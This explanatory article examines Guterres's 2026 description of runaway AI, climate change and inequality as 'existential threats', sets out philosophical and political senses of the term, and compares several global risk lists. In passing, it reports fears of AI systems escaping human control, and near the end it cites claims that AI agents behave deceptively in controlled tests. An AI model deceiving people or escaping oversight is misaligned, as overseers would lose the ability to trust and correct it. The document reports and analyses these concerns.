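# AI, Climate Change and Inequality as "Existential Threats": How the Claim Is Made and Contested

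## The UN statement of September 2026 and the three threats it named

In September 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway artificial intelligence (AI), the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. An existential threat is, loosely, a danger to the survival of something, such as humanity, a country or a way of life. Researchers who study human extinction and the collapse of civilisation use the phrase more narrowly than politicians do. Guterres applied it to all three subjects, although they mostly have their own experts and bodies of evidence.

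Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has led the UN since January 2017, and his second term ends on 31 December 2026. He can address all 193 member states but cannot make any of them act. In September 2025 he said that the UN's peace mediators "have no carrots and no sticks" (*Secretary-General's press conference following the start of the 80th Session*). Much of a Secretary-General's influence therefore comes from which problems he names and how serious he says they are.

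### The briefing and the address

Guterres named the three threats at a press briefing on 16 September, six days before world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a report by the UN's news service carried on Global Issues, says he gave nearly half of his remarks to AI, for which he wanted international guardrails. He also spoke about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, and said that de-escalation in the Middle East had to be "priority one, priority two and priority three". He did not include war among the three existential threats. He repeated the list in the same order on social media, where he called the worsening of inequalities "intolerable", as quoted in Spanish by Semana.

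Guterres built his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, around the theme of power. He told the leaders that the future would depend on "four great tests of power". The long Spanish extracts in elDiarioAR's *António Guterres* have the tests in the order war and peace, inequality, climate, AI, both where he introduces them and where he returns to them near the end. Último Segundo's *Secretário-geral da ONU alerta para avanço de guerras e IA* (2026) has the same order. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), puts inequality last, which looks like the reporter's rearrangement. So within a week of the briefing, war had moved to the top of the list, and the briefing's three threats followed in reverse order.

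The reporter's opening sentence in the Associated Press story calls climate, runaway AI and inequality "existential threats". In the story's quotations, Guterres uses "existential" only about AI, asking rivals in the field to come together, as the Cold War powers had done, "to manage shared existential risks". Taken alone, the press quotations from the address describe four tests of power, one of which carries existential risks, which is a weaker claim than the one he had made six days earlier.

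Guterres also gave a reason for treating the items together. He said that the crises were chapters of a single story about who holds power and how they use it, and he described how each feeds the others. War deepens inequality and spreads hunger; inequality determines who can afford to cope with climate change and who stays exposed to it; the climate crisis drives instability and displacement; and AI could help with all of these problems or make them worse. People can check these causal claims one at a time, and the claims don't require that any of the four could end humanity.

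### What the three names referred to

"Runaway AI" has at least two senses in Guterres's speeches, speed and loss of control. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, he said that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that nobody, not even the people building it, could keep up with its deployment (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). On 22 September, he told the Assembly that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, were becoming uncontrollable. Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) interpreted the item on the earlier list as loss of control, as its title shows. The columnist Majid Rafizadeh combines the two senses in *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*. He thinks Guterres most likely meant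 systems whose abilities grow faster than human understanding and safeguards, so that people could lose oversight of them.

Guterres also raised complaints about AI that neither sense covers. He objected to weapons that choose whom to kill and to the use of children as guinea pigs for unregulated systems. "The danger is technology without accountability," he told the Assembly. A company can fully control its system without being held accountable for what the system does, so a good part of his case for regulating AI would stand even if no AI ever escaped human control, though that part would be harder to call existential.

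The climate crisis is the warming of the planet by greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, and the heat waves, floods, droughts and rising seas that result. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. Rafizadeh puts recent warming near or above 1.4°C, with 2023, 2024 and 2025 among the warmest years on record. In September 2025 Guterres was still asking governments for national plans that would "keep the 1.5 degree limit alive". By January 2026, Mishra reports in *UN chief warns of a world in chaos*, he regarded a temporary overshoot as inevitable but not irreversible. In his last address he called the crisis a profound imbalance of power between generations, "one generation consuming the future of the next". He also told the leaders that "the dangers are real, but so is the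 hope", and pointed to the spread of clean energy over the past decade. The harm he stressed in these passages is to people who will live through the crisis, and he did not forecast human extinction in them.

"Deepening inequalities" is the broadest of the three names, and its deliberate plural covers more than wealth. Guterres spoke of the concentration of wealth and of the billions of people who lack food, clean water, education, decent work and health care. WAM's *Guterres urges world leaders to de-escalate conflicts, strengthen dialogue* (2026) records that he also cited discrimination against women and girls. In January 2026 he said that the richest 1% of people held 43% of the world's financial assets. Rafizadeh adds that billionaires' wealth has reached a record $18 trillion while food insecurity affects more than 2 billion people. The 43% is a level at one moment, so it cannot show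 that inequality is deepening, but the billionaires' record does point to a change, at least at the very top. Both figures concern the distribution of wealth. Lack of food or clean water is an immediate danger to a person's life, but showing a danger to humanity takes a further argument, which the list of 16 September does not contain.

### How inequality came onto the list

Guterres had been making such lists for years. The table shows the main ones since 2023, with the items in his order where the reports give it.

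| Occasion | What he listed | How he described it |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, September 2023 | A range of threats, from climate change to disruptive technologies such as AI | "existential threats" |
| Priorities speech, January 2025 | Conflicts, inequalities, the climate crisis, technology | Ills that could, at worst, "upend our very existence" |
| World Economic Forum, January 2025 | The climate crisis and the unlimited expansion of AI | Possible existential threats |
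| Press conference, September 2025 | Geopolitical divides, conflicts, impunity, an overheating planet, new technologies, inequalities | "turbulent – even uncharted – waters" |
| Press briefing, 16 September 2026 | Runaway AI, the climate crisis, deepening inequalities | "three existential threats" |
| General Assembly, 22 September 2026 | War and peace, inequality, climate, AI | "four great tests of power" |

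AI and climate change were the first of the three to be called existential threats. *The UN chief summons world leaders to action*, a news report on Guterres's 2023 address, says he named both. The Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, first met to discuss the risks of AI that same year. China told the Council then that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Poverty appeared alongside AI and climate change in September 2024, but as a source of uncertainty. United Nations' *UN’s Guterres urges global solutions* (2024) describes leaders meeting amid wars and rising uncertainty over climate change, ending poverty and reining in AI.

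In January 2025, Guterres gave two different answers, about a week apart, to the question of whether inequality belonged among the gravest threats. In *UN Secretary-General António Guterres's Address On 2025 Priorities*, he described a "Pandora's box of ills" and named "rampant inequalities" as one of four that could at best disrupt every part of the UN's agenda and at worst threaten humanity's existence. A week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he again spoke of a Pandora's box and, in the United Nations text of the speech, listed rising inequalities among the world's troubles, but he applied the word "existential" to climate and AI.

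In the following months he kept inequality on his lists but did not call it existential. In his opening remarks to the press in September 2025, he listed inequalities "widening by the hour" as the last of six problems and called none of them existential. In January 2026 he called the concentration of wealth "morally indefensible", which is a judgement about justice, not survival. The briefing of September 2026 is the first of these occasions on which he called inequality "existential" without the hedge he used in 2025.

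War was the first of the four ills in January 2025, when Guterres spoke of "runaway conflicts" and "out-of-control technology". By September 2026, "runaway" described AI instead, and conflict was missing from the list of existential threats, though it came first among the four tests six days later. Nothing in the wars explains such a brief absence. It looks more like a speaker choosing his emphasis for the occasion than a new ranking of dangers, which is a reason not to read the list of three as the UN's considered assessment of what could destroy humanity.

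### The weeks around the statement

The prominence of AI on 16 September is easier to explain. Earlier that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans (NDTV, September 2026). Sputnik, which wrongly calls him Jacob Steinhardt, reports that he feared a race between companies towards a point of no return and an apocalyptic outcome as early as late 2027. It adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether safety methods hold up, then put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in developing more powerful models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who heads rival OpenAI, supported him.

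President Trump had played down the risk from AI shortly before Guterres warned about it, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*. At the briefing, Guterres responded to the industry's proposal by saying that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries observed them. On 23 September, the day after his address, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, according to the Associated Press.

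In his address, Guterres cited the alarm of AI's own developers, telling the Assembly that even those who created AI say they are going blind in front of it. Their testimony deserves attention because they have money at stake in the technology, but it is a different kind of evidence from a temperature record or a count of financial assets. The developers are describing what they fear from systems that mostly do not exist yet, and informed people disagree about those fears.

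Reactions to the list focused on its third item, inequality. Common Dreams' *Not Just AI and Climate* (2026) singled it out in the headline as the addition and presented the wealth gap as a problem with solutions within reach. Rafizadeh considered the word "existential" itself, asking whether each item could permanently halt humanity's progress, a much stricter standard than severe disruption. The first question the statement raises is whether runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities are each existential, and in what sense.

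The other question is whether the three threats belong together. Guterres grouped them because no government can deal with any of them alone, but that is also true of pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he left off the list. Rafizadeh describes the grouping as a technological risk added to the climate crisis and to a "socioeconomic dynamic that multiplies both". If that is right, inequality is on the list because it makes the other two dangers worse, and someone could fully share Guterres's concern about inequality and still deny that it is the same kind of threat as AI.

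## Four meanings of "existential threat"

People who write about global dangers use "existential threat" in at least four senses. It can mean human extinction, the permanent loss of what humanity could have become, or the end of a particular state, people or way of life. Using the phrase can also be a political act that claims emergency priority for a problem. Guterres applied it to all three threats he named without specifying which sense he meant. Evidence that settles whether something is an existential threat in one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

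### Human extinction

In the plainest sense, an existential threat is something that could leave no humans alive. Researchers call the chance of that outcome an extinction risk. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two faults in this definition. First, humanity will eventually die out anyway because the universe will run down, so the concern should be premature extinction. Second, if humans evolved over a very long time into another intelligent species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without anyone being harmed. Her revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to have good or bad experiences.

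A war that killed everybody would meet both definitions. If conscious machines replaced humanity, that would meet only one, because no humans would survive but intelligent and sentient life from Earth would go on. Greaves allows that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though many people would still call it one.

### The loss of humanity's potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its wider meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortened this, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*) and an existential risk as a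 risk that threatens such destruction. Ord doesn't mention extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent.

Bostrom places existential risks within a general scheme for ranking harms, which he set out most fully in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The scheme classifies each risk by its scope (how many people it affects) and its severity (how badly it affects them). Scope has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity has three: imperceptible (people barely notice the harm), endurable (the harm is significant but does not completely ruin their quality of life) and crushing (the harm kills them or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life). An existential risk is pan-generational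 in scope and at least crushing in severity. Neither genocide, which he classes as crushing but local, nor a thinning ozone layer, which he classes as global but endurable, meets both conditions.

In this scheme, "existential" describes how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is, so a risk can be existential and very unlikely. Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be certain of that at the time.

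The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes. The classes depend on the idea of technological maturity, by which Bostrom means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens | An example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Someone releases an engineered virus that kills everyone |
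| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally flawed and beyond repair | Machines without consciousness replace people, leaving great wealth and nobody to enjoy it |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | Humanity meets hostile extraterrestrials |

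Permanent stagnation can be a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even if a global nuclear war caused civilisation to collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. The plateau could lie somewhat above today's level of technology, so even a world where everyone lived a little better than now, for ever, would count as an existential catastrophe.

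Bostrom sets the bar this high because he thinks humanity's whole future is at stake. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because it would also cancel all the history that might have followed. He believed most people see it the other way round. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for a billion years, about 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) future lives are possible. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

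### How permanent the loss has to be

"Permanently" is the hardest word in Bostrom's definition to apply, since people living under a tyranny can't know whether it will last for ever. Greaves tests the idea that "potential" means the best future still open to humanity by imagining a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Because a good future is still possible, humanity would have lost none of its potential by this definition, which seems plainly wrong.

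She prefers to work with expected value, the average worth of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Her definition compares the damage an event would do with the damage extinction would do. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*V* − *V*<sub>C</sub> > α (*V* − *V*<sub>X</sub>)

where *V* is the expected value before the event, *V*<sub>C</sub> is the expected value if the event happened, and *V*<sub>X</sub> is the expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. The Greek letter α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves thinks 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable.

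To illustrate the test with made-up numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand, 5 under a lasting dictatorship and 0 after extinction. If people have a 1% chance of overthrowing the dictatorship and getting back to 100, the expected value falls to about 6. That loss of 94 is enough whether α is 50% or 90%. If the chance is 25%, the expected value is about 29, and the loss of 71 is enough if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The definition's boundary is therefore vague, which Greaves accepts because the idea it is meant to capture is vague in the same place.

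In another of her cases, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows, and everyone else still reasonably hopes for a successful revolt. Greaves wants to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, even if the public learns of it later or never. She therefore calculates *V*<sub>C</sub> from what an event would cause, not from what news of it would reveal. This means an existential catastrophe could already have happened without most people knowing.

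### The end of a state, a people or a way of life

A threat can be literally existential even if it endangers only one community. In 2002, Bostrom classed such threats as local and terminal, meaning that they either annihilate the group or cripple it so badly that its members can never live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples are permanent enslavement and genocide that annihilates a people, and he notes that such genocide happened to several Indian nations.

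It matters here what would cease to exist. A state can dissolve while all its citizens survive, and a language can die out among people who are growing richer. Political speakers often don't specify what is threatened, and the meaning of "our existence" can shift from the lives of citizens to the borders of a country or the customs of its majority.

Some critics think that the philosophers' interest in humanity as a whole leads them to overlook these losses. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, complains of "a stunning lack of attention in existential risk studies" to work on the history and prevention of genocide. Such critics can also object to Bostrom's 2002 remark that even the worst catastrophes of the past, though tragic for those they struck, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The remark follows from his scale, on which anything that humanity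 as a whole survives and recovers from looks small, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to stop a genocide.

### A claim to emergency priority

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School asked what people do when they call something an existential threat. They called this process securitisation. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a "referent object" faces an immediate threat to its survival and asks for emergency measures that break the normal rules. The referent object may be a state, a nation, an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the actor has securitised the issue. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitising move".

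The theory treats such a declaration as a speech act, a use of words that changes a situation as well as describing it, like saying "I do" at a wedding. Road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out. The number of deaths therefore can't explain why governments treat road deaths as an ordinary policy problem but have used the threat of terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war since September 2001.

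The claim behind a securitising move can be true or false. A minister who warns of an invasion may be right about the threat and still be asking for powers that Parliament ought to refuse. Guterres's list was at most a securitising move, made by an official whom governments are free to ignore.

Buzan and his colleagues were wary of securitisation because it takes an issue out of ordinary debate and can lead to excessive responses. Some of their critics reply that the climate crisis is dire enough to warrant it. Floyd, who also studies securitisation, reports that it is hard to say when a securitisation has succeeded, because governments in liberal democracies do not always use exceptional measures against a threat.

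Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, combined this theory with the study of existential risk and proposed a security policy centred on human survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with opening the subject but regard his proposal as itself a securitising move. Someone would have to decide what humanity's interest is, and they fear it would be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. They also object to treating risks as threats, because a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk concerns conditions that might make harm possible later. Such conditions are everywhere and never fully disappear, so emergency powers against them might have no natural end. This is a good reason for caution about the response, but it doesn't settle how likely the catastrophes are.

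### Global catastrophic risks and risk factors

When people call something existential, they sometimes mean a global catastrophic risk, which is a risk of very great harm worldwide from which humanity could recover. Some forecasters set the threshold at the death of 10% of all people. Writers disagree about where existential risk begins. For Sears, an existential threat is anything that could cause at least the collapse of civilisation. If civilisation collapsed and people rebuilt it over five centuries, the episode would be existential by his standard but only a global catastrophe by Bostrom's.

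A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe from another source more likely or worse. Ord uses the idea in *The Precipice*, and Fitch, introducing an interview with him, describes risk factors as things that won't bring about humanity's demise but could make people much more susceptible to threats that would. Weak international institutions are an obvious candidate. A risk factor's contribution is the difference between the probability of catastrophe with it and without it. If the chance of an existential catastrophe this century were 3% with hostile relations between the great powers and 2% without them, the hostility would account for one percentage point. These figures are invented, but any claim that something is a risk factor implies a similar difference and some path from the condition to the catastrophe. A risk factor can matter more than a direct risk, since one percentage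 point is far higher than estimates of the existential risk from asteroids over a century.

### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases, such as a low-lying island state that becomes uninhabitable, a war that kills a tenth of humanity but permits recovery, a stable worldwide tyranny, and a century of severe but reversible global poverty.

| Case | Human extinction | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | End of a state, people or way of life | Global catastrophe with recovery |
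|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island state becomes uninhabitable | No | No | Yes | No |
| War kills a tenth of humanity | No | No | Very likely, for some | Yes |
| Stable worldwide tyranny | No | Yes, if practically permanent | Yes, for self-governing peoples | Only if it ends |
| Century of reversible poverty | No | No | Possibly | Yes |

None of the cases involves extinction. Securitisation could happen in any of them, since a leader can call any problem an emergency and an audience can accept or reject that claim.

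The islanders lose their territory and perhaps their state, and no later recovery elsewhere restores either. They may all survive, though, and keep their language and religion in another country. The threat is therefore literally existential for the state, possibly for the nation, but not for humanity.

Bostrom's nearest example is a world war fought with conventional weapons. He calls such a war "extremely horrible" but classes it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that it could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups. At today's population, the war would kill roughly 800 million people, which is less than one ten-millionth of his 10<sup>16</sup> possible lives.

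Whether a global tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how long it lasts. Bostrom calls a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years endurable, and he puts "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential corner of his 2013 chart. A tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, classed as permanent stagnation if the rulers blocked technical progress and as flawed realisation if they completed it.

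The century of poverty fits the philosophers' definition worst, although it might do more harm than the war. If poverty killed eight million people a year, it would match the war's death toll by the end of the century, and billions of others would have lived badly. This harm counts for almost nothing under Bostrom's concept so long as humanity recovers. He describes a delay of several million years as brief when he discusses how soon a mature civilisation puts its resources to good use. A person can accept that the poverty is not an existential catastrophe and still think preventing it should come first.

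### Arguments that change sense halfway

Evidence that something is an existential threat in one sense does not justify the priority claimed for existential threats in another. Suppose a campaigner shows that rising seas will make an island state uninhabitable and concludes that climate change is an existential threat. She then argues that existential threats deserve priority over nearly everything else because they could destroy humanity's whole future. Each statement can be true in some sense of "existential". But her evidence concerns one state, and the argument for overriding priority rests on Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which the loss of the island does not put at risk. To justify that priority, she would need separate evidence that warming could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

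A sceptic can make the same mistake in the other direction by pointing out that warming won't kill everyone, concluding that it isn't an existential threat, and dismissing the islanders as alarmist. But the islanders meant that it threatens their country's existence, and they may be right.

A threat that is existential in one sense is sometimes existential in another. If humanity died out without successors, its potential would be lost and every state would end. The reverse does not follow, because a permanent tyranny would destroy humanity's potential while leaving billions of people alive. Evidence that hunger makes wars more likely shows that hunger is a risk factor, but calling it existential would also require estimating how much more likely it makes them and how often humanity would be unable to recover from such wars. A parliament's vote for emergency powers shows that a securitising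 move has succeeded, but it is not evidence of how many people the danger could kill.

### Whether the definition depends on contested values

Critics object that the philosophers' definition brings in disputed opinions about the far future. Bostrom partly agrees, calling existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, he says, but nobody can identify a flawed realisation or a subsequent ruination without judging which futures are worth having.

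Philosophers also dispute how bad extinction would be. Greaves explains that the claim that it would be enormously bad follows quite naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On that view, the 10<sup>16</sup> missing lives are a colossal loss. The loss is less clear on a person-affecting view, which holds, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, because people who never exist cannot miss anything. Philosophers who give strong priority to reducing suffering may also doubt that extinction would be bad overall, and some hold that other animals would be better off without humans.

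Bostrom replies that extinction is bad on many moral views besides totalism. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes science, the arts and the hope of a more just society. Extinction would also frustrate strong preferences people now have, including some about their grandchildren. It would break a duty to pass on what earlier generations handed down, and many religious believers would see it as the destruction of God's work. Bostrom adds that anyone who is sure that a small genocide is wrong, and that a large one is no less wrong, should expect killing everyone to be wrong too.

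This is a strong reply when extinction comes through violence or disaster. Anyone who cares about people now alive should find the death of eight billion people terrible, whatever they think about the distant future. But the reply doesn't show how much worse the death of everyone would be than the death of 99%, and the claim that extinction takes priority over other disasters depends on that difference. Bostrom accepts that moral theories may differ substantially about this priority.

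The reply also covers only part of the definition. A brutal and permanent world tyranny probably still belongs in it, since Greaves expects even people who doubt that extinction is bad to count such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Including the comfortable plateau is much harder to defend, because nobody in it need suffer, die early or want anything more. Calling it a catastrophe requires a firm belief in the value of what humanity might otherwise have achieved.

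## What lists of global threats include and omit

Guterres's list is one of many. A Lancet Commission lists 17 threats, but four other lists are more comparable to his. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the oldest of these four, a 22-word statement, on 30 May 2023. The Center called for the "risk of extinction" from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 researchers, engineers and executives signed the statement, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

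The other three lists date from 2026. In January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the American atomic bomb project, set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, where midnight stands for global catastrophe. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published the same month, covers 33 risks, which more than 1,300 people ranked in a survey. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five and comes from the Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012.

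| List | Author and date | Members | How the authors chose them | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three existential threats | António Guterres, 16 September 2026 | Runaway AI, the climate crisis, deepening inequalities | He gave no rule, but stressed the need for cooperation between governments | Reporters, and the leaders about to meet in New York |
| Statement on AI | Center for AI Safety and signatories, 30 May 2023 | AI, pandemics, nuclear war | AI is the subject, and the other two are examples of "societal-scale" risks | The public, governments and the AI industry |
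| Doomsday Clock | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2026 | Nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats, AI and other disruptive technologies | Experts judge how close people have come to destroying their world, chiefly through their own technology | The public and governments |
| Global Risks Report | World Economic Forum, 14 January 2026 | 33 risks, including trade conflict, war, polarisation, inequality and adverse outcomes of AI | The Forum supplies the risks and respondents rank them by severity | Business leaders and governments |
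| Global Catastrophic Risks | Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, asteroids | Dangers to the lives of a large part of humanity, on several continents | Policymakers, researchers and civil society |

Climate change is missing only from the 2023 sentence, and only Guterres left out war altogether. Inequality appears on two lists, his and the Forum's. He gave no rule for choosing his three threats, and the Forum's threshold is low enough that its 33 risks include disruption to an important supply chain. The foundation, which lists only dangers to a large part of humanity, mentions inequality only within its chapters, for instance to explain that richer people cause far higher emissions. It treats inequality as a contributing cause of catastrophe, not as a catastrophe in itself.

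### What each author means by AI

AI is the only danger on all five lists, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because the lists describe different risks from AI. Guterres referred to systems that develop too fast or escape human control, while the one-sentence statement of 2023 concerns systems that could cause human extinction. The Forum's section on AI covers jobs and society as well as military uses.

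The foundation treats the threat from AI most narrowly. Its chapter on AI, by the political scientist Denise Garcia, is about decision support systems, which are programs that analyse battlefield data and recommend actions to commanders. These systems may fail badly in situations unlike those in their training data, and their speed leaves leaders less time to think. Garcia considers the use of AI in nuclear command the gravest risk, because leaders might feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

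In this account, AI is a risk factor for nuclear war. The argument doesn't require believing that a machine could turn on its makers, and the weapons already exist. But the chapter leaves out the possibility that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without military involvement, or that a terrorist could use one to help make a virus. A government could adopt all of Garcia's proposals for military systems, including more transparency, legal accountability and outside oversight, and still have no policy on the civilian models that worried the 2023 signatories.

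Of the 33 risks in the Forum's survey, adverse outcomes of AI rose furthest in rank between the short-term and the long-term list, so respondents seem to regard them mainly as a danger for later. But because ranks are relative, AI may have risen either because respondents fear it more in the long run or because they expect other problems to fade.

Ranks can also change quickly. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which governments use tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other, rose eight places in one year to lead the World Economic Forum's ranking of risks over the next two years. The rise reflected real trade disputes, but it also suggests that current news influences respondents' answers.

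The Bulletin combines all its threats into one time on a clock, which its experts set by judgement, not by a formula. The clock stood at 100 seconds to midnight when Common Dreams' *Our Planet, Our Future* (2021) described it, and five years later it stands at 85. Nobody can tell from the clock alone how much of that change is due to AI, or convert 85 seconds into a probability of disaster.

### Why the 2023 sentence mentions pandemics and nuclear war

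In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gives reasons for comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He points out that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argues that it is "not too early" to set up institutions for AI. He says governments have successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needs "the same level of effort". Neither point requires an AI catastrophe to be as likely as a pandemic or as deadly as a nuclear war.

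The headline of the same press release goes further and compares the size of the dangers, describing the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". Some reporters read the statement itself that way too. TechTarget's *A look at risk of extinction from AI statement* says it "bluntly equates" the danger of AI with that of nuclear war and pandemics.

At least one signatory, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, wrote on his blog two days after publication that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had paid attention to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not to the word "extinction", and he saw all three as risks to take seriously without panicking. The number of signatures is therefore not a reliable count of people who expected extinction, or even thought it possible.

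The short text attracted so many names partly because it left these questions open. The organisers' modest stated purpose was to "open up discussion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. He also called the statement a "coming out" for people in the industry who had expressed such worries only in private.

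Hendrycks gives no reason in the press release for leaving out climate change, although he counts climate scientists among the signatories. A defender could say that the sentence is about extinction, and that warming is less likely to kill everyone than an engineered virus. This defence only loosely fits the wording, which calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", not extinction risks. Some researchers also doubt that even a nuclear war would end the human species. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists climate change and environmental damage alongside nuclear weapons and AI as human-made threats to civilisation.

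The words "such as" mark the two comparisons as examples, so signing the statement did not mean denying that climate change is a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, which reports on the statement, compares competition between AI developers to climate change, traffic jams and overfishing. These are all collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party has a reason to carry on.

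### Objections to the comparisons

On the day the sentence appeared, a philosopher, an AI developer and a computer scientist published a reply on the website of the AI group fast.ai. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They thought the other dangers were plainly urgent because the pandemic was still going on, Russia's aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change, "not mentioned in the statement", had very likely begun.

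Lazar and colleagues then argue that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger is further off and depends on a future scientific advance, they think the harms that AI is already causing or is sure to cause should come first. One of these harms is greater inequality, so they raise both subjects that the signed sentence leaves out. They also think that people misusing AI will be able to cause any given harm long before a rogue system could do so unaided.

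This is a powerful argument against executives who signed the sentence and went on building more capable systems. It is less convincing against the researchers who signed, because a danger that lies years ahead can still need work now if the preparations take years. In 1988, when most of the harm from warming lay decades ahead, a Toronto conference declaration called climate risks "second only to a global nuclear war", as quoted by Kemp in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*. Under a strict test of urgency, governments would have dealt with something else. Lazar and colleagues accept that extreme future risks should be part of the discussion, and they want institutions that prepare for new dangers as well as reducing present ones, but they oppose letting the extreme risks dominate.

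Tim Miller, co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre of AI and Digital Ethics, told Information Age that it was "ridiculous" to put AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. He described those threats as "things that can happen tomorrow", since a pandemic had just happened, the climate was already changing and several countries had nuclear weapons. He considered a superintelligent system that developed its own goals and decided to destroy humanity speculative. He also argued that such warnings draw attention away from the harms of present systems. Miller himself added climate change to the comparison, as the sentence does not mention it.

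Miller's argument is about evidence, but that evidence need not be a past catastrophe. He counts nuclear war as a real danger, though no war has yet killed most of humanity, because the weapons exist and are ready to use. The same test for AI is whether systems capable of such harm exist. In 2023 Miller could say that the most powerful AI anyone knew how to build "predicts word sequences". That no longer describes AI agents well. Rafizadeh writes that agents already seem to behave deceptively in controlled settings and that the tasks they can do are rapidly becoming more complex. But deceiving people in a test takes much less than killing everyone would, so Miller's word "speculative" still fits extinction by AI better than it fits nuclear war.

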